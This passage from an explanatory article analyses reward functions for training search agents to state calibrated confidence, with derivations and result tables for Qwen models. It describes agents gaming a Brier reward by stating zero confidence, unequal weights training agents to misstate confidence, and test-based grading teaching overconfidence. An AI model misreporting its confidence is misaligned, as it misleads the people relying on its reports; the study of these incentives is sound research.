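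Let *q* be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first reward they tried subtracts a Brier penalty from the payment for a correct answer:

*R* = *y* − λ(*q* − *y*)²

For any positive λ, the agent maximises its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. But when λ = 1, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is correct (1 − 1 = 0) or wrong.

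An agent can fall into this trap during training even as its reward rises. Suppose it gets 30% of its answers right and always states 90% confidence. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81, or −0.27. Dropping its confidence to zero raises the reward to 0, but correct answers then get the same reward as wrong ones, so training no longer favors correct answers. Stating 30% would raise the reward further, to 0.09, but the agent has to learn to do that during training.

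The researchers also tried λ = 1/3 and a new formula, the margin-separated reward:

- correct answer: *R* = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)
- wrong answer: *R* = −β₂*q*²

Both β₁ and β₂ are positive. The possible payments show how the rewards differ:

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, λ = 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 2/3 to 1 | −1/3 to 0 |
| Margin-separated | 1 to 1 + β₁ | −β₂ to 0 |

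Under the margin-separated reward, a correct answer always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one. Whether it encourages accurate confidence depends on the two weights. If the agent's true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is

E(*q*) = *p*[1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)] − (1 − *p*)β₂*q*²

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

2*p*β₁(1 − *q*) − 2(1 − *p*)β₂*q* = 0

and therefore

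*q* = β₁*p* / (β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*))

The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. Unless *p* is 0 or 1, the result equals *p* only if β₁ = β₂. An agent with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67% if β₁ is twice β₂, and 33% if β₂ is twice β₁. Unequal weights would train an agent to misstate its confidence even with a perfect grader.

When both weights equal some number β, the formula simplifies to

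*R* = (1 + β)*y* − β(*q* − *y*)²

This is (1 + β) times the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β). For β = 1/2, it is 1.5 times the reward with λ = 1/3. The important change is therefore keeping λ below 1, which the simpler formula can also do.

The table gives results on NQ, one of the two question sets used in training, and on SimpleQA-verified, which was new to the agents.

| Model and reward | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE | NQ AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
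|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Brier λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Brier λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 61.1% | 0.363 | 0.563 | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
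| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier λ = 1 | 65.2% | 0.221 | 0.693 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier λ = 1/3 | 67.7% | 0.281 | 0.629 | 40.5% | 0.177 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, margin-separated | 69.3% | 0.238 | 0.637 | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 45.7% | 0.452 | 0.634 | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier λ = 1 | 28.5% | 0.115 | 0.918 | 33.1% | 0.036 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier λ = 1/3 | 44.2% | 0.274 | 0.718 | 40.1% | 0.127 | 0.912 |
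| Qwen3-4B, margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.272 | 0.724 | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

With λ = 1, calibration looked excellent, but accuracy usually fell, and the smallest model answered only about half as many NQ questions correctly. The margin-separated reward kept accuracy close to the ordinary level or raised it, while improving both ECE and AUROC. Its advantage over λ = 1/3 was small. Xuan and colleagues attribute it to the strict gap in reward between correct and wrong answers, but the reward with λ = 1/3 also has such a gap.

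The higher AUROC matters most, because lowering every confidence by the same rule would not have raised it. The ECE comparison was less demanding because the researchers adjusted the ordinary agent's confidence with a fixed setting. For the smallest model, this lowered ECE on NQ only from 0.528 to 0.500. A correction fitted to past outcomes might have done far better, as it did for GPT-5.2-Codex.

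The trained agents also remained poor forecasters on familiar questions. On NQ, the smallest model had a Brier score of 0.303 with the margin-separated reward, but it would have scored 0.248 by stating its average accuracy every time. All three models did worse than that constant forecast on both training sets but better on SimpleQA-verified.

Some of the improvement carried over when the agents switched from stored Wikipedia pages to live web search. Xuan and colleagues report that calibration improved while accuracy barely changed. Accuracy stayed at 76.2% for the smallest model, and went from 70.3% to 71.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 85.3% to 85.0% for Qwen3-4B. Better calibration did not always mean that a model was better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, rose from 0.659 to 0.823 for the smallest model but fell from 0.825 to 0.765 for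 Qwen3-4B.

The same kind of reward also improved calibration in a 3-billion-parameter agent trained to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, from 0.687 to 0.519 on AIME 2025 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On the AIME problems, its confidence still differed from its success rate by more than 50 percentage points on average. These results show that the method works with another tool, but they don't show that an agent trained on search would carry its caution over to code.

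All of these tasks had reference answers, so the grader could score confidence against the truth. Most coding work has only tests. In the invented example from earlier, 60% of the work was correct but 69% passed the tests. An agent trained with a Brier reward on those test results would learn to state 69% confidence on average, matching the pass rate but overstating the chance that its work was correct by nine percentage points.
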